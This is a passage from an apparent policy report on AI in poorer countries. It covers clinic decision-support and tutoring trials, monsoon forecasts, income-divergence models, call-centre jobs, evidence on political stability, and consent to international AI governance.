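Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, see most patients. In January 2025 it introduced the current version of AI Consult, which checks an officer's notes during the visit. GPT-4o reads the record after each step and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red signal before they can continue, but may then ignore the advice.

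*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits during the rollout, when Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

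A stricter trial followed within days, led by the research programme that the Kenya Medical Research Institute runs with Wellcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same problem, needed emergency or hospital care, or suffered harm. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. The groups had different mixes of clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The likely range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may not have helped patients.

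The officers' odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or an appropriate treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Either these better decisions made little difference to how patients fared, or the trial was too small to detect the difference. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, and detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Most patients in the trial had infections or fevers, and 98 in 100 did well in either group, which left little room for improvement.

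The officers also usually did not follow the advice in full. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

Penda had the same problem in the first month of its rollout, when officers with the tool resolved only slightly more red alerts than officers without it. Managers then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, showed every officer how they ranked, and praised those who used the tool well. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for the advice to help, and coaches persuaded them to write during the visit. The tool's effect on errors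 then grew. But Penda was also speeding up the software and rewriting its instructions during the early weeks, and the officers were gaining practice, so the improvement can't be credited to coaching alone. Nobody added incentives to use the tool in the later trial. Some of the comparison officers may also have learned from the tool during the earlier rollout, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

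Penda already had much of what a tool like AI Consult needs. It had kept digital records since 2017, it audited its clinicians, and its clinics had their own laboratories and pharmacies. Engineers also adjusted the tool so that it would not recommend tests the clinics couldn't do. Michigan Public (2026) reports the case of an infant whom a clinical officer would have sent home. The tool prompted a closer check, the officer heard signs of a possible heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it and prescribed medicine. In a district with no specialist, the same alert would have produced a correct diagnosis but perhaps no treatment.

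Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. Those clinics have more room for improvement, but they are also less likely to have digital records for the tool to read, or the tests and drugs needed to act on its advice.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

Knowing when the monsoon will arrive helps farmers decide what to plant, how much and when. In May and June 2025, the Indian government texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states an AI-assisted forecast of when the rains would begin in their area, two to four weeks in advance. The University of Chicago, whose researchers took part, reports in *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* that the forecast was accurate in an unusual season.

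Farmers can use these forecasts without knowing that AI is involved or how to question it. Forecasters supply the expertise, and the government already had farmers' phone numbers from its income-support scheme. In a randomised trial by Burlig and colleagues, summarised by the Innovation Commission (2025), farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more land, added crops and spent 34 percent more before the harvest. Farmers who got bad news cut back. The trial tested the value of a forecast, regardless of who or what produced it, and shows that information alone can change behaviour. But farmers also need the means to act on it, and those without savings or credit can't spend 34 percent more on seed and fertiliser.

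Other trials have been less encouraging. In Maharashtra, farmers who received weather and market information by text message did not change their behaviour. In Colombia, similar messages cut farmers' labour costs by more than $103 each, but the estimate is imprecise.

The Indian government decided to send the 2025 AI monsoon forecast to everyone, so researchers could not randomise who received it across the country. In the state of Odisha, officials and researchers instead randomised how it was delivered, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by PxD, a non-profit that sends farmers advice by phone. Farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) received recorded voice calls as well as texts, while those in 61 blocks received only texts. Surveyors then asked 2,058 farmers what they remembered, planted and harvested. Since both groups received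 the forecast, the trial tests the voice calls, not the AI forecast. Farmers who can't read may get the forecast only through the call. The state of Telangana is going further by sending its own AI weather advice in the local language as text, voice notes and pictures, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

### Trials that change the complement

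The table sets out what people in each trial had besides the AI, and what the comparison group received.

| Trial | Supplied with the AI | Already in place | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya | Local instructions for the assistant, reminders | Smartphones, mostly college-educated owners | Written guides, reminders |
| English, Nigeria | Trained teachers, prepared prompts, extra hours | Computer labs | Ordinary schooling |
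| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | Tablets or computers | Trained teachers, normal lessons | The same lessons, no AI |
| Clinics, Nairobi (2026 trial) | Alerts within patient records | Digital records, laboratories, pharmacies | The same records, no alerts |
| Forecasts, Odisha | Voice calls | Phones, official farmer lists | The same forecast, by text only |

The clearest tests of how complements affect an AI service come from recent experiments in schools, where researchers kept the AI tutor the same and varied how much help pupils had in using it.

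In two randomised trials, *Access is Not Enough* (2026) compared children who used an AI reading platform alone with children who had an adult beside them to keep them working, not to teach. Both groups had time set aside for the platform. Nearly half of the children working alone never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult present added one to four minutes, so use remained very low even with support. In Sierra Leone, where teachers made Gemini part of the timetable, pupils averaged about 100 minutes a week. If each hour of use raises scores by 0.016 of a standard deviation, as Google estimates, five minutes a week over a 36-week school year would raise them by about 0.05 of a standard deviation, which would be hard to detect in a typical trial.

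In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils for two years with Khanmigo, an AI tutor attached to the exercises on the online learning site Khan Academy. Pupils gained about as much as they would have from the exercises alone. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they got something wrong. A companion experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), also changed the structure of the exercises. Requiring pupils to get three answers in a row right did not by itself improve later test scores. Scores rose most when an AI tutor was built into that routine, but the evidence was only marginally significant. This experiment comes closest to the four-group test, and it suggests that AI and a good routine are complements.

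Teachers also need to learn how to use AI. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, report that when a local partner introduced a chatbot to teachers in Sierra Leone, many could not at first phrase questions that produced useful answers. Some became regular users through training, trial and error, and tips from colleagues. Björkegren and Blumenstock also warn that AI systems built for rich countries may recommend things a school doesn't have, such as digital whiteboards. Current models probably handle badly phrased questions much better than the 2023 chatbot did, so learning to phrase them well may be becoming less important.

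### Effect per dollar

Only De Simone and colleagues, among these researchers, have published a full cost. The Nigerian pilot cost about $48 per pupil, including preparing the materials, so $100 bought about half a standard deviation of improvement in English. They estimate that the pilot's gain equals 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. That estimate is high partly because pupils learn little in an ordinary year, between 0.15 and 0.21 of a standard deviation in reading by one World Bank estimate for low- and middle-income countries.

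They also estimate that the higher test scores would raise a pupil's future pay by about 14 percent, which has a present value of $7,767 to $12,517 over a 40-year career. Dividing by the $48 cost gives $161 to $260 of benefit for each dollar spent. The wage figure comes from Kenya because there was none for Nigeria, and the calculation assumes that a gain measured right after a six-week course lasts for life. Among Contractor and Reyes's students, the gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.21 in a week.

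A more cautious estimate assumes that a full year of the programme, at $124 per pupil, would achieve no more than the six-week pilot did, which gives a return of $62 to $100 per dollar. The best comparison without generative AI is with programmes that use technology to teach children at their actual level instead of their official grade. A review of 150 education programmes in poorer countries, which De Simone and colleagues cite, found that these return $65 per dollar on average. In India, an after-school programme with older adaptive software raised Hindi scores by 0.23 in four and a half months, about the same gain as the Nigerian pilot produced in six weeks. On this evidence, AI tutoring is about as good an investment as the best existing programmes, and perhaps better. It may also be easier to expand, because a chatbot doesn't need a bank of thousands of graded exercises.

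AI Consult costs about $0.04 per patient to run. If it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the computing cost is $8 per failure prevented. At the most favourable end of the range, the cost is about $3, and at the least favourable end, the tool prevents no failures. Officers with the tool also prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, which saved about $0.15 per patient, more than the AI cost. These figures exclude the cost of the records system, the engineers and the coaches.

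Penda also has an older, non-AI programme for comparison. In 2019 and 2020 it built simple decision trees into its records to remind officers of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, adherence to the guidelines rose from 40 percent, the national average, to over 90 percent. Korom and colleagues credit both the reminders and other quality work done at the same time, and there was no comparison group. Still, the rise is so large that a poorly run clinic might do well to start with reminders and add AI later.

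Otis and colleagues give no cost per business, though the figure would be of little use for measuring cost-effectiveness when the average gain may be zero. They note that the gain among stronger firms, if real, matches that of the most effective business training programmes at a fraction of the cost. An organisation that could tell in advance which owners would benefit might therefore run a good programme, although it would be helping the owners who needed it least.

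### Whether AI needs complements or replaces them

Some people doubt that AI will do for poor countries what mobile phones did, for reasons that go well beyond electricity and data. They argue that AI helps most with office work, while more than half of workers in low-income countries farm. It also works less well on people who are missing from its training data. In a South African screening study, for instance, a program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal ones. And people often need something other than advice. Early detection of breast cancer saves few lives where chemotherapy is unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. Several things are usually missing at once, so supplying one achieves little.

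The case against putting infrastructure first starts from the same shortages. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Existing clinics, drugs and schools are more useful with trained people, who are among the most expensive resources to supply. If AI can do part of their work for a few cents, it eases that shortage. Agweyu and colleagues cite evidence that in low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of the deaths that health care could have prevented occur among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. Better clinical decisions may have helped many of those patients more than new buildings.

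Much of the disagreement is about whether knowledge or the means to act on it is scarcer, and this varies by task. Tutoring consists mostly of explanation and practice, and a pupil who understands the material doesn't then need a drug or a loan, which may be why the school trials show the clearest gains. A diagnosis still has to be followed by treatment, and business advice helps only owners who can tell which of 24 suggestions to follow. In the formula that takes the smaller of access and complements, AI raises the total only where access to expertise is the smaller.

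The school trials also suggest that AI can take over the part of an expert teacher's job that involves giving lessons. In Nigeria, teachers did not give lessons, and one adult could supervise about 30 pupils, so a school short of good English teachers could still run the programme. But none of these trials has yet replaced the adult who gets pupils to sit down and start, and where researchers left children alone with an AI tutor, many never opened it. This is still good news for countries short of teachers, because a supervisor takes far less time to train than a specialist.

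Health care lacks a comparable test. Penda's clinics had medicines and laboratories, so its trials could not show how much an accurate alert helps in a clinic without them. A trial in rural public clinics could give some of them AI, others a reliable supply of medicines, others both, and the rest neither. If AI helped only the clinics with medicines, the sceptics would be right about health care, and a government would know to pay for medicines first.

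## Effects of uneven AI adoption on incomes and political stability

A tutoring trial measures AI's benefit to one group of pupils, but AI's effect on a country's income also depends on how many people use it, how heavily they use it, and who earns money from it. Economists have modelled the possible effects on rich and poor countries, and there are some early data on jobs. The evidence on political stability comes almost entirely from earlier economic shocks and technologies.

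### How incomes diverge when a technology reaches everyone

New technologies reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, whereas people in most countries could try ChatGPT soon after its release. Yet the income gap between rich and poor countries is far wider than it was two centuries ago.

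Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, explain this by separating how late a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. Over two centuries, the delays in poor countries moved closer to those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Late arrival accounts for a significant part of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier version, they attributed 80 percent of the divergence since 1820 to these patterns.

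A country that adopts technologies later than the leader but uses them as much follows the same income path some years behind. If the leader's income grows by 2 percent a year, a country 45 years behind has 41 percent of the leader's income, and one 10 years behind has 82 percent. Shorter delays do not make up for using technologies less. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten technologies each reach a rich and a poor country on the same day, and that each raises productivity by 10 percent in the rich country but by 5 percent in the poor one, which uses it half as much. After all ten, the rich country is 2.6 times as productive as before and the poor one 1.6 times.

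AI seems to be following the later pattern. The gap between Singapore and Nigeria, for example, is much wider in Claude use per person than in the share of people who use AI.

Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, sorted countries into four groups by how they compared with the United States, using 1,097 five-year observations. On average, a country took 16 years to leave the lowest group for capital per worker, 32 for schooling and skills, and 44 for total factor productivity (output from a given amount of capital and labour). Poor countries have therefore acquired machines and schooling faster than they have learned to use them productively.

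Countries with below-median schooling and skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, while those above the median took 28. Much of this gap reflects differences in initial productivity and income. Once Imam and Temple adjusted for these, schooling and skills no longer clearly predicted which countries would leave the group, though they still predicted faster productivity growth.

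Imam and Temple also calculated how AI might change these waiting times. If it raised every country's chance of moving up, the average stay in the lowest group would fall from 44 years to 29. If it mainly helped countries with stronger skills, the average stay would rise to 59 years, and more than half of all countries would still be in the lowest group a century from now. The economists chose how much AI would change these chances, so the figures are not forecasts.

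### Wages, profits and cheap expertise

AI could also reduce demand for what poor countries sell. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue that it may reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. Many of those countries grew by selling cheap labour, and AI tends to reduce the need for labour. It may also reduce the need for natural resources, which many of them export. And it tends to create markets in which a few firms, mostly in rich countries, take nearly all the business.

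AI can also narrow the wage gap between rich and poor countries. *What will AI do to global inequality?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a standard trade model in which rich countries have more workers with formal education. If AI can do those workers' jobs, their kind of work becomes plentiful and its price falls. Farmers and garment workers then earn relatively more, and wages in rich and poor countries converge. But the profits go to whoever owns the AI models, chips and data centres. In the trade model, the South would need to receive about two-thirds of AI's profits to stop the income gap from growing, and it now holds a low single-digit share of AI capital.

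The income gap between North and South depends heavily on the size of those profits. In an invented example, 20 people in the North earn $30,000 each and 80 in the South earn $10,000. AI changes their wages to $25,000 and $12,000, which cuts the wage ratio from 3 to 2.1. Northerners also receive 95 percent of AI profits. If profits are 12 percent of world income, the ratio of total incomes is 2.8, slightly lower than before AI. If they are 41 percent, it is 5.8.

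Profits might not grow that large. The post acknowledges that if AI companies compete hard, prices fall towards the cost of running the models and users keep most of the gain. Text answers already cost very little. The wage prediction could also be wrong. AI may make educated workers more valuable instead of replacing them, and wages would then diverge too.

Governments of poor countries could also lose tax revenue. When a bank in Nairobi replaces a clerk with foreign software, Kenya can no longer tax the clerk's salary, the clerk has less to spend locally, and the software company pays most of its profit tax elsewhere. Kenya already charges a value-added tax on foreign digital services, but this recovers only some of the loss.

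Less expensive expertise is a gain to weigh against these losses. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries achieve in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred, if governments quickly improve power, internet access, skills and institutions. The tutoring results from Nigeria and Sierra Leone make part of this claim believable because they came from schools with few specialist teachers.

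So far, few people in poor countries benefit much from the time that AI saves workers. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate that this time is worth $2.7 trillion a year worldwide, or 3.4 percent of GDP. Their concentration index for this value averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries but is near 1.0 in developing ones, where a small group of professionals generates virtually all of it. The estimate prices the hours saved at what they would cost an employer, so it does not measure extra output or income.

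### What the models estimate

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model of the world economy to estimate how much AI would add to GDP in ten years. They set each region's productivity gain with this formula:

Productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

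Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could substantially affect. Access is 1 where a region can get all the technology it needs. In services and construction, for example, low-income countries have a preparedness of 0.35 and an exposure of 0.47, compared with 0.77 and 0.67 in the United States. The formula gives them (0.35 × 0.47) ÷ (0.77 × 0.67), or about a third of the American gain.

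Economists disagree widely about the benchmark, so the researchers used high and low values for it. These imply American productivity gains of 4.3 and 1.5 percent over the decade. The table shows the resulting rise in GDP, which also includes the effects of extra investment and trade.

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
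| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia and others | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The low-income group has only eight countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh. Kenya, Ethiopia and many of the poorest countries are in the last row, and the researchers gave them the low-income group's scores for preparedness and exposure.

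An American gain of 5.4 percent over ten years, twice the 2.7 percent gain of low-income countries, widens the ratio of their incomes by only 2.6 percent (1.054 ÷ 1.027). In another scenario, emerging and low-income countries other than China have limited access to chips and data, which halves their productivity gains. The American GDP gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, and the ratio widens by about 3.5 percent. Better preparedness closes only part of the gap.

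The model's assumptions could bias its results in either direction. Cerutti and colleagues excluded foreign ownership, so the model omits profits that flow from poor countries to American shareholders. They also left out unemployment. Their productivity figures date from early 2025 and may be far too low. If both GDP gains were five times as large, the income ratio would widen by about 12 percent.

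Newer estimates point in a similar direction but cover a wider range. *AI Meets Trade*, a model of the OECD and G20 economies, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person. Countries that adopt AI slowly still gain from cheaper imports. The sample leaves out nearly all low-income countries, where the gain could be even smaller. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, point out that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which most of the gains arise.

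Suppose AI adds 1.0 percent a year to a rich country's growth and 0.5 percent to a poor country's. After ten years the rich country's income is 10.5 percent higher than it would have been, and the poor country's is 5.1 percent higher. The ratio of rich to poor income is therefore about 5 percent higher than without AI. This may slow the poor country's catching up without reversing it. If the rich country starts with ten times the poor country's income, and without AI they would grow by 2 and 4 percent a year, the ratio after ten years would fall to 8.2 without AI and to 8.7 with it.

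The gap may also open and later narrow. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, modelled economies that choose when to adopt AI. In their model, better-prepared economies adopt early and immediately grow faster, while a rising cost of capital slows growth in those that wait. This divergence is temporary but could last a long time, and reforms that improve skills and productivity lead economies to adopt sooner.

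UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, announced in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), warns that without strong policy, AI could reverse the long decline in inequality between countries. The report gives less support for any particular number than the IMF's model does. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, began a presentation of the report by recalling how badly people forecast technology, giving the example of Thomas Edison, who was sure that motion pictures would put an end to reading.

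### Call centres and outsourced work

Call centres are a good place to look for lost demand because their work is mostly conversation and many of their customers are in rich countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no earlier quarter in data going back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

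In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work. After ChatGPT launched, it stalled or declined while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause, though companies may also have been correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. Of the workers who moved to other jobs, 10.8 percent went into fields such as technical support or software, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

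By contrast, contact centres and similar businesses in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of such work, added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million. The whole outsourcing industry had 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue. These industry association figures appear in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan.

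Both sets of figures could be right. Companies may be closing call centres in rich countries and sending some of the remaining work to Manila, where AI makes each worker more productive. One study that Punongbayan cites found that AI help let support workers solve 15 percent more customer problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is also easier to trade. The Philippine figures also stop at the end of 2025, while the global decline was steepest in the most recent quarter.

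AI may have slowed hiring in the Philippines even though the industry is still growing. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, and Punongbayan thinks the cut was partly a correction of ambitious expectations. American proposals to bring call centre work back to the United States could also discourage hiring.

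The industry earns about $21,000 per worker. If it shrank by 5.3 percent, the same as the world total, the Philippines would lose roughly 100,000 jobs and $2.1 billion a year. That would hurt, but the lost earnings would equal well under 1 percent of the country's economy.

Poorer countries have fewer jobs that AI could automate, but they may lose those jobs before the benefits of AI arrive. A study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, but many of those whose work AI could improve lack a reliable connection.

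### Income shocks and civil conflict

No study appears to have traced unrest to uneven AI adoption. Researchers can only ask whether similar changes caused unrest in the past and whether AI is likely to produce changes as large.

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Because wars damage economies, they used rainfall as an instrument for economic growth, since rainfall affects harvests but conflict does not affect rainfall. They found that a 5-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by about half.

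Antonio Ciccone questioned this in a 2011 comment. The original study used year-to-year changes in rainfall, and a drop can mean either a dry year or a return to normal after a very wet one. Ciccone found that the result came from the wet years, which undermines the idea that drought caused the fighting. He also found no link between rainfall and conflict in newer data. Miguel and Satyanath replied that African incomes had come to depend less on rain, so rainfall was no longer a good way to test the effect of income.

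Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found no effect of export commodity price shocks on the outbreak of new conflicts in developing countries, although higher prices seemed to make existing wars shorter and less deadly. But Dube and Vargas (2013) found that violence rose in Colombia's coffee-growing areas when the coffee price collapsed. Sharp local income losses can therefore probably worsen violence, at least where armed groups are already recruiting, but the evidence that national slowdowns start civil wars is much weaker.

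All of this evidence concerns sudden falls in income. In the IMF's model, incomes rise in every region, but poor countries gain less. A country whose income grows by 2.7 percent because of AI, while America's grows by 5.4 percent, has not had the kind of shock these studies examined.

### Young graduates, phones and protest

Losing office jobs might affect protest more than war. Call centres have been a common route into formal work for young people and women, and if those jobs disappear, some graduates may find that their education has brought them little benefit. Campante and Chor (2012), writing about the Arab Spring, found in international surveys that people who earned less than their schooling would predict were more likely to take part in protests. This is a correlation, and people inclined to protest may choose or lose jobs for other reasons.

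A trial in northern Uganda gives a reason to doubt that income affects political unrest. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2014) studied a government programme that gave cash to groups of young adults, chosen by lottery, to learn and start a trade. Four years later, participants earned 38 percent more than the comparison group but were no less likely to protest or behave antisocially. The result may not apply to job losses from AI, because losing a job may have a stronger effect than gaining one, and most of the participants were not graduates.

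Phones make protest easier to organise. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) compared African districts that gained mobile coverage at different times between 1998 and 2012, using lightning as an instrument because it slows the spread of masts. Coverage made protests more common during economic downturns but had little effect in ordinary times. The study mostly concerns basic phones, so it measures the effect of calls and texts more than that of the internet.

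*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the spread of 3G coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. Approval of governments fell as 3G arrived, but only where the state did not censor the internet. It fell more where the state censored traditional media and where there was more corruption to expose. In Europe, new coverage helped anti-establishment populist parties.

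This is the best evidence linking digital technology to political stability, and it applies most directly to the networks that governments are building so that people can use AI. Lower trust is not necessarily harmful. A government that loses approval because citizens have learned about real corruption may become more accountable. A chatbot may also affect politics differently from social media, since it answers one person's questions and does not help a crowd to gather. A government that controlled the chatbot might gain approval from it.

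### Foreign suppliers and rival powers

A country that relies on foreign AI could suddenly lose access to it. The World Bank's report advises governments not to deepen their dependence on any single supplier. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how a state that controls a central point in a network can cut others off, as when Iranian banks lost access to the international payments messaging system SWIFT in 2012.

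Losing a digital service can set off unrest, as it did in Nepal. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 foreign platforms, including Facebook and WhatsApp, for failing to register. Young people who were already angry about corruption and scarce jobs protested, security forces killed at least 19 people in one day, and the prime minister resigned the next. Nepal's own government imposed the ban, though, and social media was already part of daily life, whereas few poor countries depend on AI that much yet. The danger would grow if hospitals, tax offices or banks could no longer work without it.

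Competition between the United States and China could also destabilise poorer countries. During the Cold War, both superpowers armed governments and rebels there. Berger, Easterly, Nunn and Satyanath (2013) found that countries bought far more American goods after the Central Intelligence Agency intervened in them, especially in industries where American producers were relatively uncompetitive. A client government today might likewise have to buy AI from its patron, and pay more for worse service.

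But rivalry can benefit the countries that major powers compete to win over. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent when it held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. Poor countries may get cheaper chips or free models in the same way, and DeepSeek's free chatbot already gives African users an alternative to American ones. The Cold War is also an imperfect comparison, because its violence came largely from weapons and money for armed groups, which AI subscriptions don't supply. However, surveillance systems sold to a repressive government might increase the risk of violence.

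### Why the effect on stability may be small

Uneven AI adoption would destabilise a poor country only if AI destroyed many jobs there quickly and the people who lost them could not find others. The World Bank estimates that about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk from AI. Most workers in the poorest countries farm or trade informally, and AI changes little of that work directly.

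People also tend to compare themselves with neighbours and relatives more than with foreigners. A Malawian farmer may never learn that American incomes rose 3.1 percent relative to Malawian ones. A government might care more, but it would most likely respond through diplomacy.

Inequality within a country is a more plausible source of political instability. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) found that civil wars were more likely where ethnic groups differed greatly in wealth. AI could widen such divisions if the small professional group that now receives nearly all of its value in developing countries comes mostly from the capital or from one ethnic group. Surveys of AI use by region and ethnic group would help show where this is happening.

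## Consent to AI governance and the sharing of benefits

A government that thinks its country gains too little from AI can refuse to sign international rules, or sign them and do little to enforce them. This is why benefit sharing, which means giving countries that do not build AI access to it or a share of its gains, has become part of the debate about AI governance.

### What consent means for a state

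A treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Signatures reveal little about why a government agreed. It may think the rule is worth having, or trust the process that produced it. Most people mean this willing acceptance when they ask whether poorer countries will consent to AI governance. But a government may also go along because refusing would be too damaging. If its hospitals and tax office run on an American company's cloud, it will probably follow American conditions even if it thinks them unfair.

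A government's motive for complying matters most when circumstances change. A government that complies because it depends on a supplier has a reason to stop once it finds another. Until then, it has little reason to spend its police and customs officers' time on enforcement.

### Why AI rules may need countries that build no frontier models

Enforcing rules on training the most advanced models, known as frontier models, can require help from governments other than those of the United States and China. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created to assess the evidence. But chips can move or serve distant customers, which is why the American rule of November 2026 covers data centres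 in third countries. American officials cannot simply enter a data centre in Malaysia to see who is renting its chips, so they need the company's records or the Malaysian government's help.

Developers could also move to places with looser rules. A 100-megawatt site, the size companies have proposed for Kenya and Uganda, could hold about 40,000 GPUs. If these were H100s running at a third of their top speed, in about three months they could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that American state laws use to define a frontier model. Kenya's experience suggests that few poor countries could power such a site soon, so this concern is mostly about the future.

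Misuse is a more immediate reason to seek broad consent. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in a country where the police don't know about it. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024, argues that bans on particular uses of AI will "only be enforceable if there is global buy-in to the norm". It also notes that a system of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, even as the most advanced systems get more expensive. A rule that two governments can enforce now may therefore need the cooperation of a hundred in a few years.

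Poorer countries also have most of the votes at the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Assembly resolutions rarely bind anyone, so these votes can create institutions and lend them authority but can't compel companies to act.

The case for seeking consent is weakest for rules that control supply. The American chip rule needed no vote abroad because Nvidia has to follow American law. As long as a few companies design and make the best chips, other countries' dependence on them can largely substitute for consent. But that dependence gives little control over software that people have already downloaded.

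### How many countries take part

The UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the United Nations: the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe treaty talks, and declarations by the G7, the Global Partnership on AI, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that only the seven G7 members were parties to all of them, and that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none.

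The figure depends on what the advisory body chose to count. It left out a UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, which almost every country supports. It also did not count a country as a party merely because that country belonged to the European Union or the African Union. So the 118 countries had taken positions on AI, but they were outside the smaller groups where much of the detailed work took place. For example, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI treaty, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), five were Latin American and none were African.

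Nobody seems to have redone the count of 118 UN members that were in none of the original seven initiatives. The scientific panel used the figure again in July, and so did *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. The number must now be lower if newer initiatives are included. In February 2026, 89 countries endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members were in any of the original seven initiatives, so at least 14 of the endorsers came from the 118. The group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles for advanced AI, has also grown. It had 57 countries in October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page now lists 66.

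### What poorer countries asked for in 2026

The New Delhi AI summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) describes the declaration's seven themes, which include skills, wider access, trustworthy systems and energy efficiency. The signatories included the United States, China and Russia, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. The principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes, which made agreement easier. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

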